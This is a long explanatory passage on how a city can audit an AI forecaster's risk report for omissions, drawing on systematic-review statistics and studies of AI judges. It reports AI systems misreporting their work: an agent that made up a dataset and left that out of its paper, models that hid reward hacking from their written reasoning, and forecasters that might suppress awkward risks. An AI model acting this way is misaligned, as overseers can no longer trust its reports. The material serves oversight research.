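Before the city can find out why something is missing from the report, it needs to know that the log accounts for everything the forecaster proposed. Systematic reviewers account for their records with a flow count, which gives the number found, the number excluded for each reason and the number kept. The water plant's flow count might look like this, with invented figures.

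| What happened to the statements | Number | How the city can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in five runs | 6,500 | Add up the separate counts for each run |
| Rejected: leads to no harm that the protocol covers | 2,300 | Compare with the reporting rule |
| Rejected: the plant has no such equipment | 1,450 | Look at the plant drawings |
| Rejected: affects cost only | 900 | Ask the water engineer |
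| Rejected: physically impossible | 800 | Ask the water engineer |
| Rejected: harm begins after ten years | 350 | Check when the harm would start |
| Rejected: no reason recorded | 200 | Send back to the operator |
| **All rejected** | **6,000** | |
| Merged into branches | 500 | Read each branch beside its statements |
| **Branches in the report** | **40** | Count them |

The 6,000 rejected statements and the 500 merged ones add up to the 6,500 proposed. If the log contained only 480 merged statements, 20 proposed statements would have no recorded decision, and the city could ask for them by number. The 200 rejections without a reason already break the protocol, whatever the statements contain.

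A flow count can add up and still leave out an entire run. If the forecaster ran eight times and the operator deleted three runs, the counts for the remaining five would still add up. Ordinary software, rather than the forecaster, should therefore write the log and number the runs. The bill from the company that hosts the model is a second check, since it normally covers every run, including deleted ones.

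The flow count also does not show whether the decisions were right. To check them, the city returns to its marked list and searches the log for each absence under every name an engineer might use. "Agent reduces phosphate dose" turns up among the 900 statements rejected as "affects cost only". The engineer strikes out that reason, and the branch goes back into the report. The search takes a few minutes, but the city knows what to look for in the 6,000 lines only because the table had a blank cell for phosphate.

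Merged statements need a different check because they count as reported. On average, each of the 40 branches absorbed 12 or 13 statements. If 90 of the 500 went into "water falls short of quality targets", the engineer starts with that branch, comparing the 90 statements with the finished branch to check whether a reader could still recognise each one in it.

### How much the log adds

An operator may offer the report without the log, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor misses without the log. They studied two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run machine-learning experiments and write up the results as papers. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one the researchers had supplied. According to the log, it did this to speed up the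 work, but the paper it wrote did not mention the substitution.

For the main comparison, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. One fault was post-hoc selection, which means trying several methods and reporting only the one that scored best on the test data. Another language model, acting as the auditor, classified each project as having the fault or not. It received only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

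| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Correct answers, post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Projects with post-hoc selection that the auditor caught | 32% | 67% |
| Projects without it that the auditor wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, since half the projects were faulty. For post-hoc selection, the fault most like a forecaster dropping an unwelcome branch, giving the auditor the logs and code doubled the share of faulty projects it caught and hardly changed the share of sound ones it flagged.

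At these rates, the city would still get many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 consequence analyses involved selective reporting. With the full record, an auditor as good as this one would flag about 7 of those 10 and 24 of the 90 sound ones, so only about 22 per cent of its flags would be right. With the report alone, about 12 per cent would be right. A flag is a reason for a person to read that part of the log, but the absence of a flag is weak reassurance, because the auditor misses a third of the bad cases.

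The experiment may overstate how useful logs are. Some of the faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. When they planted data leakage, in which a system trains on the data meant for testing it, they edited the logs to match. This guaranteed that the logs contained the evidence, which a real forecaster's log might not. The comparison also added logs and code together, so it does not show how much the logs would have helped alone. On the other hand, the auditor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. A current model would probably learn more from the same record, but it could not do much better with a paper that left out the relevant facts.

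### Omissions that leave no trace

Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail on faults that never appear in the logs. For a forecaster, the clearest example is a consequence it never wrote down, because searching the log for a term such as "phosphate" would then find nothing. Records of tool calls can sometimes help. Suppose the accident database returned a report about a town where lead levels rose after a change in water treatment, and the forecaster then proposed 300 more statements without mentioning lead. The log would show that the forecaster had the evidence and didn't use it, but it wouldn't show why.

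An auditor might look for the reason for an omission in the forecaster's written reasoning, which many language models produce before they answer. A line such as "the city will refuse if the report mentions lead" would be strong evidence that the omission was motivated, but the absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that it was innocent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that write software, noting that if a suspicious action comes with no incriminating reasoning, the record may be incomplete or misleading.

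Training can cause this. In October, Google described its safety work on the model Gemini 4 Argon in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the report in which Google analysed a small training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. Google tracked reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

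During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so an overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Google also examined a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, and the sizes of the effects may differ elsewhere. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning remained worthwhile. For the city, this means an admission in the log deserves much more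 weight than the absence of one.

Keeping the reasoning out of the grading may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training on rewards can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward never assesses the reasoning directly. Experiments in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) give this some support. Researchers trained models on flawed rewards and had another model read the reasoning for signs of hacking. Some models wrote reasoning that appeared to comply with the task and then hacked in the answer, while others shortened their reasoning to brief, uninformative phrases. Replacing a weak reader with a much stronger one raised the two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a city could not solve this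 problem just by paying for a better auditor.

The city can ask the forecaster's maker whether training ever graded or penalised the written reasoning, and trust the reasoning less if it did. In the contract, the city can also forbid the maker to train the forecaster on what the audit finds in that reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise recommends keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the reward, and adds that similar pressure on the reasoning can arise without formal training. The city could create that pressure itself if it kept rewriting the forecaster's prompts until the log looked clean.

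## Testing the report against branches the overseer already knows

To find branches that the forecaster never wrote down, the city needs evidence from outside the search. One source is a list of branches the city already knows about. The city compiles this known-branch list before the search, hides it from the forecaster, and then counts how many of its branches appear in the report.

### How librarians test a search

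Librarians face the same difficulty when they measure recall, the share of all relevant items that a search finds, because nobody knows how many relevant items exist. Traditionally, they read journals page by page and treated the relevant items they found as the full set. Relative recall is a substitute that takes less work. It pools the relevant items found by several searches and measures the share that one search found.

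In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) used this approach to test three filters, which are sets of search terms meant to find reports of clinical trials in MEDLINE, a large database of medical papers. They started from 105 Cochrane reviews, which had included 2,014 trials in all. The reviewers had typically searched five databases and used two other methods, such as following up references or writing to experts. A librarian looked up each trial by name and found 1,456 of them in MEDLINE. The researchers then counted how many of those each filter retrieved.

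| Filter | Trials found, of 1,456 | Relative recall | Reviews with no trial missed, of 105 | Most trials missed in one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,422 | 98% | 86 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,370 | 94% | 72 | 16 |
| Narrow | 1,322 | 91% | 57 | 23 |

The last column comes from a single review, on herpes infections of the eye, where all three filters did badly. A filter that finds 98 per cent of trials overall can still fail on one topic, so a good average does not guarantee that the one consequence analysis a city buys will be thorough.

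The denominator also matters. The researchers did not count trials that were not in MEDLINE, which no MEDLINE filter could have found. Counting them would have lowered the broad filter's figure to about 70 per cent. The city should likewise remove from its list any branch that the protocol told the forecaster to leave out, such as a harm that begins after ten years.

All 105 reviews had used some version of the broad or medium filter in their own searches, so some trials were probably in the pool only because the filter being tested had found them. This would inflate the filter's measured recall. The other databases and methods reduce this effect but can't remove it. Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall is only as good as the combined searches behind it, and that a search can score well on it while its actual recall is close to zero. Similarly, if the city's engineers and the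 forecaster both think only of chlorine leaks and hackers, the forecaster will get a perfect score even if both have missed other risks.

### Where the known branches come from

The city can draw on incident records, earlier expert analyses and facts that it plants in the forecaster's source documents. Each has a different weakness, so all three are worth using.

Incident records show that a path to harm is real. The water engineer drops incidents that could not happen at this plant and rewrites each of the others as a branch that starts from the agent. For example, "An operator moved a chlorine sensor and the plant overdosed for a day" becomes "the agent doses from a sensor that someone has moved". Near misses that neighbouring plants reported privately to the regulator are better than famous accidents.

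Earlier expert analyses add harms that have not happened yet. The city might have a hazard study from the last time it replaced its pumps. It can also ask a few people to write down their worries about the plan, separately and before they see any AI output. They should not all be engineers, since technical assessors tend to miss slow harm and human error. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a post about checking computer-written text, Reiter notes that somebody has to decide which content is essential for the reader, and that this takes knowledge of the field. The list of known branches needs the same judgment, because padding it with trivial ones would make it a test of how thoroughly the report covers trivial risks.

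A planted fact is a made-up detail in the forecaster's copy of the plant documents, from which a careful analyst would infer a new branch. For example, the city could add a note to the electrical drawings that the phosphate pump and its low-dose alarm share a fuse. If that fuse blew, the phosphate would stop and the alarm wouldn't sound. The forecaster can't have seen this fact in training, so it can report the branch only by reading the drawings and reasoning from them. The note should never go into the drawings that the plant's staff use. Before anyone acts on the report, the city must also remove every conclusion that depends on the invented fuse, including any probability that the fuse raised.

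### Keeping the list secret

To keep the list secret, the overseer must leave it out of the prompt and out of any folder or email account that the forecaster's search tools can read. The company that sells the dosing agent and the forecaster's operator shouldn't see it either.

Before the first run, the city can give the regulator a hash of the list so that the operator can later confirm that the city did not add awkward branches after reading the report.

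The list loses its value once the operator learns what is on it. If the city says which branches are missing, the operator can adjust the prompts until those branches appear, and the next score will measure that adjustment. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, where they let software rewrite the prompt for an AI checker. On the 20 cases used to choose between prompts, the winning prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original. On 47 cases the software had never seen, it scored 2.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be noise. The city should therefore hold back part of its list for any rerun.

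### Twenty-one out of thirty

Suppose the city's list has 30 branches and two people find 21 of them in the original report. That version was saved before any corrections, so the lead branch counts as missing even though the city has since had it restored. The figures are invented.

| Origin of the known branch | On the list | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Published accidents | 12 | 11 |
| Private near-miss reports and expert analyses | 12 | 7 |
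| Planted facts | 6 | 3 |
| **All** | **30** | **21** |

Recall of the known branches is 21 ÷ 30, or 70 per cent. With only 30 branches, a few lucky or unlucky hits would change that figure a lot, so the city should report a range with it. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For a share p out of n items, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 30, the middle of the interval is 0.677 and each end is 0.156 away from it, so the interval runs from about 52 to 83 per cent. The middle is below 70 per cent because the formula pulls small samples towards a half, which also keeps the interval from running past 100 per cent when a forecaster finds nearly everything.

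The interval is wide. It contains the 80 per cent recall that the city would have calculated if it could have counted all 50 relevant branches, but also values not much above half. Sampson and colleagues work out that for a search with 90 per cent recall, about 100 known items give an interval of roughly 82 to 94 per cent. Few cities could list 100 serious branches for one plant. Several cities that use the same forecaster could pool their lists, but the result would average over plants where the forecaster does well and plants where it does badly.

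The formula also assumes that the 30 branches are a random sample from a larger set, but someone already knew about each of them, and known harms are usually easier to find than those nobody has thought of. The 70 per cent therefore measures recall of known harms, and the share of all relevant branches in the report may well be lower. Estimating how many branches nobody has listed requires a different method, which compares separate searches.

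Training data inflate the figure further. A language model has probably read about every well-known water accident and can list them without examining this plant. The forecaster in the example found 11 of the 12 published accidents (92 per cent), but only 10 of the other 18 branches (56 per cent). The sample is too small to prove that memory explains the difference, but the 56 per cent better indicates how well the forecaster handles something new. The interval for that figure runs from 34 to 75 per cent. Incidents that happened after the model's training ended are also useful test cases, provided the forecaster can't find them through web search.

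The only published accident missing from the report is the lead branch, and the city has already traced that omission to a bad rejection in the log. The city can look up the other eight omissions in the log and sort them into branches the forecaster never proposed, branches it rejected, and branches it merged into others. It can separately test whether all nine omissions favour approving the plan.

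### When a vague branch counts as a match

The figure of 21 depends on what the two readers accept as a match. For example, someone defending the forecaster could say that the report's branch "water falls short of quality targets" covers lead.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The agent underdoses phosphate and lead passes the legal limit" entails "water falls short of quality targets", but the reverse does not hold, because water can also fall short by tasting of chlorine. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses entailment in the most detailed of three scoring methods, which counts a known fact as covered only if something in the text under test entails it. A reader who instead checks whether the known fact entails the text will give credit to any branch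 that is vague enough.

Pure entailment can be too strict, though. In the city's known branch, the agent cut the phosphate to meet a cost target and staff took six months to notice. A report entry that described the underdosing and the lead but not the motive or the delay would not entail that branch, yet it would have warned the city. The protocol's merging rule is a sensible compromise because it compares only the fault, the harm and the chance to step in.

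The table shows how three rules would treat the lead branch and the whole list. The entry in the third column is one the forecaster might have written but didn't.

| Rule for a match | "Water falls short of quality targets" | "Agent underdoses phosphate; lead passes the legal limit before the next tap test" | Found, of 30 | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same general topic | Match | Match | 27 | 90% (74–97%) |
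| Same fault, harm and chance to step in | No match | Match | 21 | 70% (52–83%) |
| Every detail the same | No match | No match | 15 | 50% (33–67%) |

In this example, the choice of rule changes the figure by 40 points, more than the width of the interval around 70 per cent. An interval does not account for that choice. The city should write its rule into the withheld part of the protocol before the report arrives. When it publishes the main score, it should also give the scores under a looser and a stricter rule.

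The score also depends on how finely the city divides its own list. If the city split the lead branch into separate branches for homes, schools and the hospital, the forecaster would have found 21 of 32, or 66 per cent, with no change to the report. Working with real data, Dejl and colleagues scored the same answers from one model by two methods and got 0.71 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is complete. They think the lower score arose because that method divided the source texts into more facts.

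Two people should separately match the known branches to the report, without knowing where each branch came from, and quote the passage they think covers it. A third person settles the disagreements. If they disagree often, the matching rule is unclear, and the city should say so when it reports the figure.

### Why not ask another AI what is missing?

Matching 30 branches against 40 takes perhaps an afternoon. An overseer with hundreds of reports, or with no list, will want a second AI system to check each report for important omissions. Language models have been very bad at this, even in cases far easier than the water plant.

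*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very easy version of the task. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines. A short program could do this perfectly. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2 out of 100, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6.

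Three of the models did much better when the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting real ones. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code changes, while their scores for omissions were 56.9 per cent lower on average. (The ease with which models notice an odd insertion is also a warning about planted facts. A note about a shared fuse has to look as dull as the notes around it, or finding it will prove little.)

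The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on relevant parts of its input. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to pick out. To test this, they marked each gap with "missing line", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The blank phosphate cell in the city's table helps a human reader notice the omission in much the same way.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tasks with newer models, including GPT-5.2, and still found deletions harder to spot than insertions. Its main finding concerns text with stray spaces inside words, which scanning software often produces. In three model families, accuracy on deletions was lowest when the text was moderately broken up and partly recovered when spaces separated every letter. A city that feeds scanned incident records to an AI checker should clean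 up the text first.

In real use, nobody has a complete original to compare with the report. In August, Fox and colleagues studied something closer to that situation. Their lead author works at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools. They looked at AI systems that listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note, and at other AI systems, called judges, that check the notes against the transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on an audited list from the consultation. The other was the same except that the researchers had removed one fact (298 pairs) or added or altered something (202 pairs).

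The study tested eight judge designs, varying the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of times the judge was asked. Depending on the design, judges scored the flawed note below its complete twin 79 to 94 per cent of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when content had been omitted. Chance would give 50 per cent. A real user would have only one note. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3 per cent of those with an omission and 6.5 per cent of those without, which is no better than chance.

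Medical judges that rate whole answers for completeness do little better. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared such judges with clinicians on two datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset and 0.50 to 0.66 on the other. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

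### Turning absence into presence

In the notes study, checking for specific facts worked better than asking what was missing. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the rest by severity. The judge then decides, one fact at a time, whether the note contains each, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This method caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the judge to follow much the same procedure, and gave it room to reason, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

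Both methods still missed most of the omissions, and the rates changed a great deal on notes from commercial products. There, the first method caught 51.7 per cent of notes with a known omission, but it also flagged 22.4 per cent of the notes in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. Because the rates vary this much, an overseer can't rely on an error rate from someone else's test.

Giving a judge a list of facts helps, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. Without the list, the judge ranked 57 per cent of the omission pairs correctly. When the researchers supplied the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63 per cent correctly, and when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact, it ranked 79 per cent correctly. For the city, this means asking a judge 30 separate questions, one about each known branch, and requesting the passage that answers each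 question.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of that gain. Complete notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission 92.9 per cent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. At the same rate of false alarms, averaging caught 7.6 per cent of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 per cent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from other medical tests, in which models covered low-stakes items well but often left out urgent ones. It recommends that a safety-critical omission cap the score, however good the rest is. The city could adopt a similar rule and fail any report that omits a known path to death, lasting illness or a breach of a legal limit, whatever its recall.

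Nearly every method the researchers tried failed to detect one type of omission. In 57 of the test pairs, they had removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The rule about critical facts flagged none of the 57. A consequence analysis could have the same defect if the branch on phosphate dosing omitted lead but a paragraph about pipe maintenance mentioned it in passing. The matching rule should therefore specify whether a passing mention counts. A good reason not to count it is that a councillor who reads only the dosing branch would not see it.

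Dejl and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite, that simply asking works well. They compared three ways of measuring how much of a set of source texts an answer covers. One broke the texts into single statements and tested which ones the answer entailed. Another turned the texts into questions and compared the answers from each source. For the simplest, they gave a model everything and asked it to list the covered and missing facts. They tried each method with five models on two datasets built around conflicting sources, and checked 50 outputs of each method by hand.

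| Method | Outputs fully correct |
|---|---|
| Single statements and entailment | 48% |
| Questions and answers | 66% |
| Ask the model directly | 88% |

The direct method was more sensitive to the choice of model, and on long texts it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words. Still, 88 per cent is impressive, and the set-up explains much of it. The model had the source texts and instructions to list and sort facts, so it was carrying out presence checks even though nobody had split them into steps. The researchers assume that the texts contain all the key information, which is reasonable for an answer drawn from three web pages.

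At the water plant, no document records everything that could follow from giving the agent control, so a checker has nothing to work through line by line, as they would with a transcript of what a patient said. Even the plant drawings supply only the planted branches and a few others. The city can run presence checks for missing branches only if somebody has already written those branches down.

If the judge writes the list of branches itself, it can leave some out, just as the forecaster can. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models recognise members of a set with how well they list them. In one test, a model was given 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it didn't have to recall any words from memory. The largest model tested scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to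 list all those that fitted.

These were older models answering without time to reason. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap on this kind of task fell from 0.26 to 0.01. But reasoning nearly closed the gap because a short rule defines the set, and nobody has a short rule for which consequences of a plan matter. When models wrote tests for computer code, a task that also lacked such a rule, reasoning helped one model and not another.

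Chen and colleagues also planted errors in finished lists and asked models to review them. The models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A second model that reviews a draft of the known-branch list is therefore likely to delete doubtful branches but unlikely to add forgotten ones. If lead is not on the list when the checks begin, the report can pass every check without mentioning lead.

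## Estimating how many branches no search has found

To estimate how many branches nobody has listed, the city can borrow capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist nets some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If most of the fish in a second catch carry a mark, the first catch probably took a large share of the lake's fish. If few do, the lake holds many more. In the same way, the city can order a second search and check how many of the branches it finds are already in the report.

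### The overlap between two searches

Suppose a second searcher, who has not seen the report, finds 30 branches. (The figures about the plant are still invented.) The original report has 40 branches, and 24 appear in both lists, so the two searches together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different branches.

Let N be the number of relevant branches, including any that neither search found. The second search found 24 of the 40 branches in the report, and 30 of all N. If it was as likely to find a branch that is in the report as one that isn't, those two shares should be about equal:

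24/40 = 30/N, so N = (40 × 30)/24 = 50.

In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ branches and have m in common, the estimate is n₁n₂/m. This simple version breaks down when the searches have nothing in common, and it tends to run high in small samples. Chapman's formula corrects for both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For the water plant, this gives an estimated total of 41 × 31/25 − 1, or 49.8 branches, so about four are missing from both lists. The size of the overlap is partly luck, and a 95 per cent interval that allows for this puts the total between about 47 and 60.

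Public health researchers use the same method to check how complete disease registers are. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* (Van Goethem, Van Den Bossche and colleagues, 2021) estimated the share of diagnosed infections that reached the national reference centre. Over five years the centre had recorded 11,017 cases with complete personal details, and a separate network of laboratories had recorded 4,548. The researchers matched 3,869 cases across the two by date of birth, gender and postcode. Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 12,950 cases, of which the centre had recorded 85 per cent. The researchers also surveyed almost every licensed laboratory in the country about 2019, which gave a figure of 83 per cent.

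### The four assumptions

The two Belgian results agree well, but the researchers warn that their estimate depends on four assumptions and that health records probably don't fully meet the last two. The table applies the assumptions to the water plant.

| Assumption | What the city needs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches draw on one fixed set of branches | The same plan, documents and rule for merging | Branches that only one searcher could have listed reduce the overlap, so the estimate is too high |
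| Matching is correct | Readers who can recognise one branch in two wordings | Missed matches raise the estimate and false matches lower it |
| The searches are independent | A second searcher whose chance of finding a branch doesn't depend on whether the first found it | Shared habits make the estimate too low |
| Every branch is equally easy to find | A slow loss of pipe coating that comes to mind as readily as a chlorine leak | The estimate is usually too low |

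To keep the set of branches fixed, the city should give the second searcher the same documents as the forecaster, including the planted facts. It also has to stop one searcher from dividing branches more finely than the other.

Branches are harder to match than patients, who have dates of birth. Even in Belgium, 1,573 records lacked a detail needed for matching. Adding those records to the totals raised the estimate by 2,400, to 15,350. At the water plant, the estimate would rise from 50 to about 60 if readers overlooked four true matches, and fall to about 43 if they accepted four false ones. The city should use the matching rule it already has for the known-branch list.

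If the searches aren't independent, the estimate of unfound branches can be too low or too high. A searcher who had read the report would repeat its branches, which would increase the overlap and make the report look more complete than it is. A searcher rewarded for finding gaps would avoid the obvious branches, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

### When some branches are harder to find

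The assumption of equal chances does the most damage, because it can fail even when the two searchers have never communicated. Suppose the plan really has 80 relevant branches. Half are obvious, and each search finds any one of them with probability 0.9. The other half are obscure, and each search finds any one of them with probability 0.1. On average, the searches would produce these numbers:

| | Obvious branches | Obscure branches | All |
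|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| In the first search | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| In the second search | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| In both | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |

The estimate is 40 × 40/32.8, or about 49, so the city would conclude that the report covered 82 per cent of the branches when it covered half. Both searches found mostly the obvious branches, so their heavy overlap is very weak evidence about the 40 obscure ones.

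However, the derivation needs only one of the two searches to give every branch the same chance of being found. If the second search does this, the estimate holds however lopsided the report is, so the city should put its effort into the second search. It could, for example, draw cells at random from the protocol's table and pay an expert to analyse each one thoroughly. The branches the expert finds would then depend on chance rather than on how easily they come to mind. This works only for harms that fit the table, so the city would have to compare the expert's branches with only those branches in the report that also fit it.

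### A branch that every search suppresses

Now suppose the plan has 60 relevant branches, and both searches always leave out the same ten, perhaps because each searcher wants the city to approve the plan. As before, the first search finds 40 of the other 50 branches, the second finds 30, and 24 are in both. The estimate is still 50, and it would be 50 however many branches both searches always left out.

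No formula based on overlaps can correct this, because a branch that no search finds changes none of the counts. A second run of the same forecaster is therefore a poor second search. If the forecaster rejects "agent reduces phosphate dose" in every run because it "affects cost only", the agreement between runs will look reassuring, but every run will have missed the risk from lead.

If only the forecaster suppresses branches, an honest second searcher will find some of them, which shrinks the overlap between the two searches and raises the estimate, as it should. Capture-recapture can therefore detect the effect of a motivated omission if the second searcher doesn't share the motive. It can't show that the omission was motivated, because an accidental one shrinks the overlap in the same way.

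### Estimates from repeated runs

The city has six searches to work with, the five runs the protocol required from the forecaster and the second search. Together they found the same 46 branches, and the logs show how many searches found each one. Suppose 12 branches turned up in only one search and 8 in exactly two.

Chao's estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses just those two counts. If f₁ is the number of branches seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimated number never seen is

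f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/16 = 9,

which gives a total of 46 + 9, or 55. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, explain the idea with animals. If an ecologist has seen many animals only once and few twice, there are probably a lot more that the ecologist has missed completely.

The result is a lower bound. Suppose the number of times the six searches find a branch follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent, fairly rare events, with a mean λ that can differ between branches. The expected numbers of branches found zero, one and two times (f₀, f₁ and f₂) are then the sums, over all branches, of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² can't exceed 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two are equal only if every branch has the same λ, so the formula underestimates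 the number of missing branches when some are harder to find than others.

Extra searches can greatly improve the estimate when some branches are obscure. In the example with 80 branches, two searches gave an estimate of 49. Five independent searches with the same probabilities would find 56 branches on average, 13.1 of them once and 3.2 twice. Chao's formula would then give about 83, slightly too many because the Poisson model doesn't quite fit so few searches. But if each search had only a one in a thousand chance of finding any given obscure branch, five searches would usually find none of them and the estimate would be about 40. If the forecaster always suppresses a branch, no number of searches will find it.

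The formula in Bron and colleagues gives a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 80 around the estimate of 55. The interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on just 12 branches that turned up once, and the city should check those first. If the water engineer found that four of them were impossible at this plant, 42 branches would remain, 8 of them seen once, and the estimate would fall from 55 to 46.

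A related method, Good-Turing estimation, predicts how much of the next search will be new. Suppose the six searches mentioned branches 150 times, counting a branch once for each search that found it. Dividing the 12 branches that only one search found by the 150 mentions gives 8 per cent, so about 8 per cent of the mentions in another similar search should be of branches that no earlier search found. At 25 mentions per search, that is about two new branches.

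The 8 per cent figure estimates how often a searcher would mention the missing branches. Those branches could account for more or less than 8 per cent of the danger, because how often a branch is mentioned need not match how likely or serious it is. A forecaster may mention ten kinds of sensor fault in every run and lead contamination in only one run out of fifty, yet the lead could do more harm than all ten faults together.

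These estimates also offer a better stopping rule than stopping after a fixed number of statements with nothing new. Bron and colleagues report that reviewers who stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row often end up with low recall or save little work. Their cautious alternative is to stop only when the upper end of the interval, rather than the estimate itself, is close enough to the number found. With 46 branches found and an upper end of 80, the city would order more runs.

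### What happened when reviewers tried it

Systematic reviewers have used these methods to estimate how many articles their searches missed. Bron and colleagues tested Chao's estimator on a collection of 2,481 documents, 120 of which were known to be relevant. They used a committee of five machine-learning programs that each suggested documents for a reviewer to label. After 500 simulated decisions, the committee had found 92 relevant documents, of which 40 were each suggested by only one program and 33 by exactly two. Chao's formula estimated a total of 116 relevant documents, with an interval from 103 to 145. A second version of the estimator, which also used the documents that three or more programs had found, gave 125.

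Both estimates were close to 120, but the conditions were easier than any at the water plant. Every document was already in the collection, someone had labelled them all, and none of the five programs had an incentive to leave one out.

In a real review, the estimated number of missing articles can depend heavily on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* (Friedrich, Groll and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis by Rücker and colleagues of two medical reviews. For each review, Rücker's team estimated the number twice from the same data, once using a model whose terms they chose by hand and once using a model whose terms were chosen by an automatic procedure called boosting.

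| Review | Missing articles, model chosen by hand (95% interval) | Missing articles, boosting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked stents in the bile duct | 82 (52–128) | 127 (86–186) |
| Iron overload in sickle cell disease | 140 (116–168) | 188 (159–223) |

Friedrich and colleagues favour boosting because it was robust against overfitting (fitting a model to chance patterns in the data). But nobody had a full count of the missing articles to check either model against. In the sickle cell review, each model's estimate lies outside the other's interval. An interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing a model or a matching rule, so the city should calculate its estimate in more than one way and publish all the results.

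The method is more reliable when the items are easy to identify. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall and colleagues (2019) needed to know which of 16,088 studies were listed in PubMed. They looked for each study in three ways, by comparing the text of the citations and by searching two other databases for links. They estimated from the overlaps that they had found 98.8 per cent of the linked records. Branches are harder to identify than PubMed records because people can disagree about whether two sentences describe the same branch.

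### How much a language model knows but has not said

A forecaster's runs are samples from what it could say, so researchers can apply the same statistics to a language model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* with a procedure called KnowSum. To estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knew, they asked it 30,000 times to name 20 theorems. They checked each answer against reference sites such as Wikipedia, and treated two names as one theorem if they led to the same page. They then counted how often each theorem had appeared. From these counts they estimated how many new theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions, using a smoothed version of the Good-Turing formula because the original's estimates can swing wildly.

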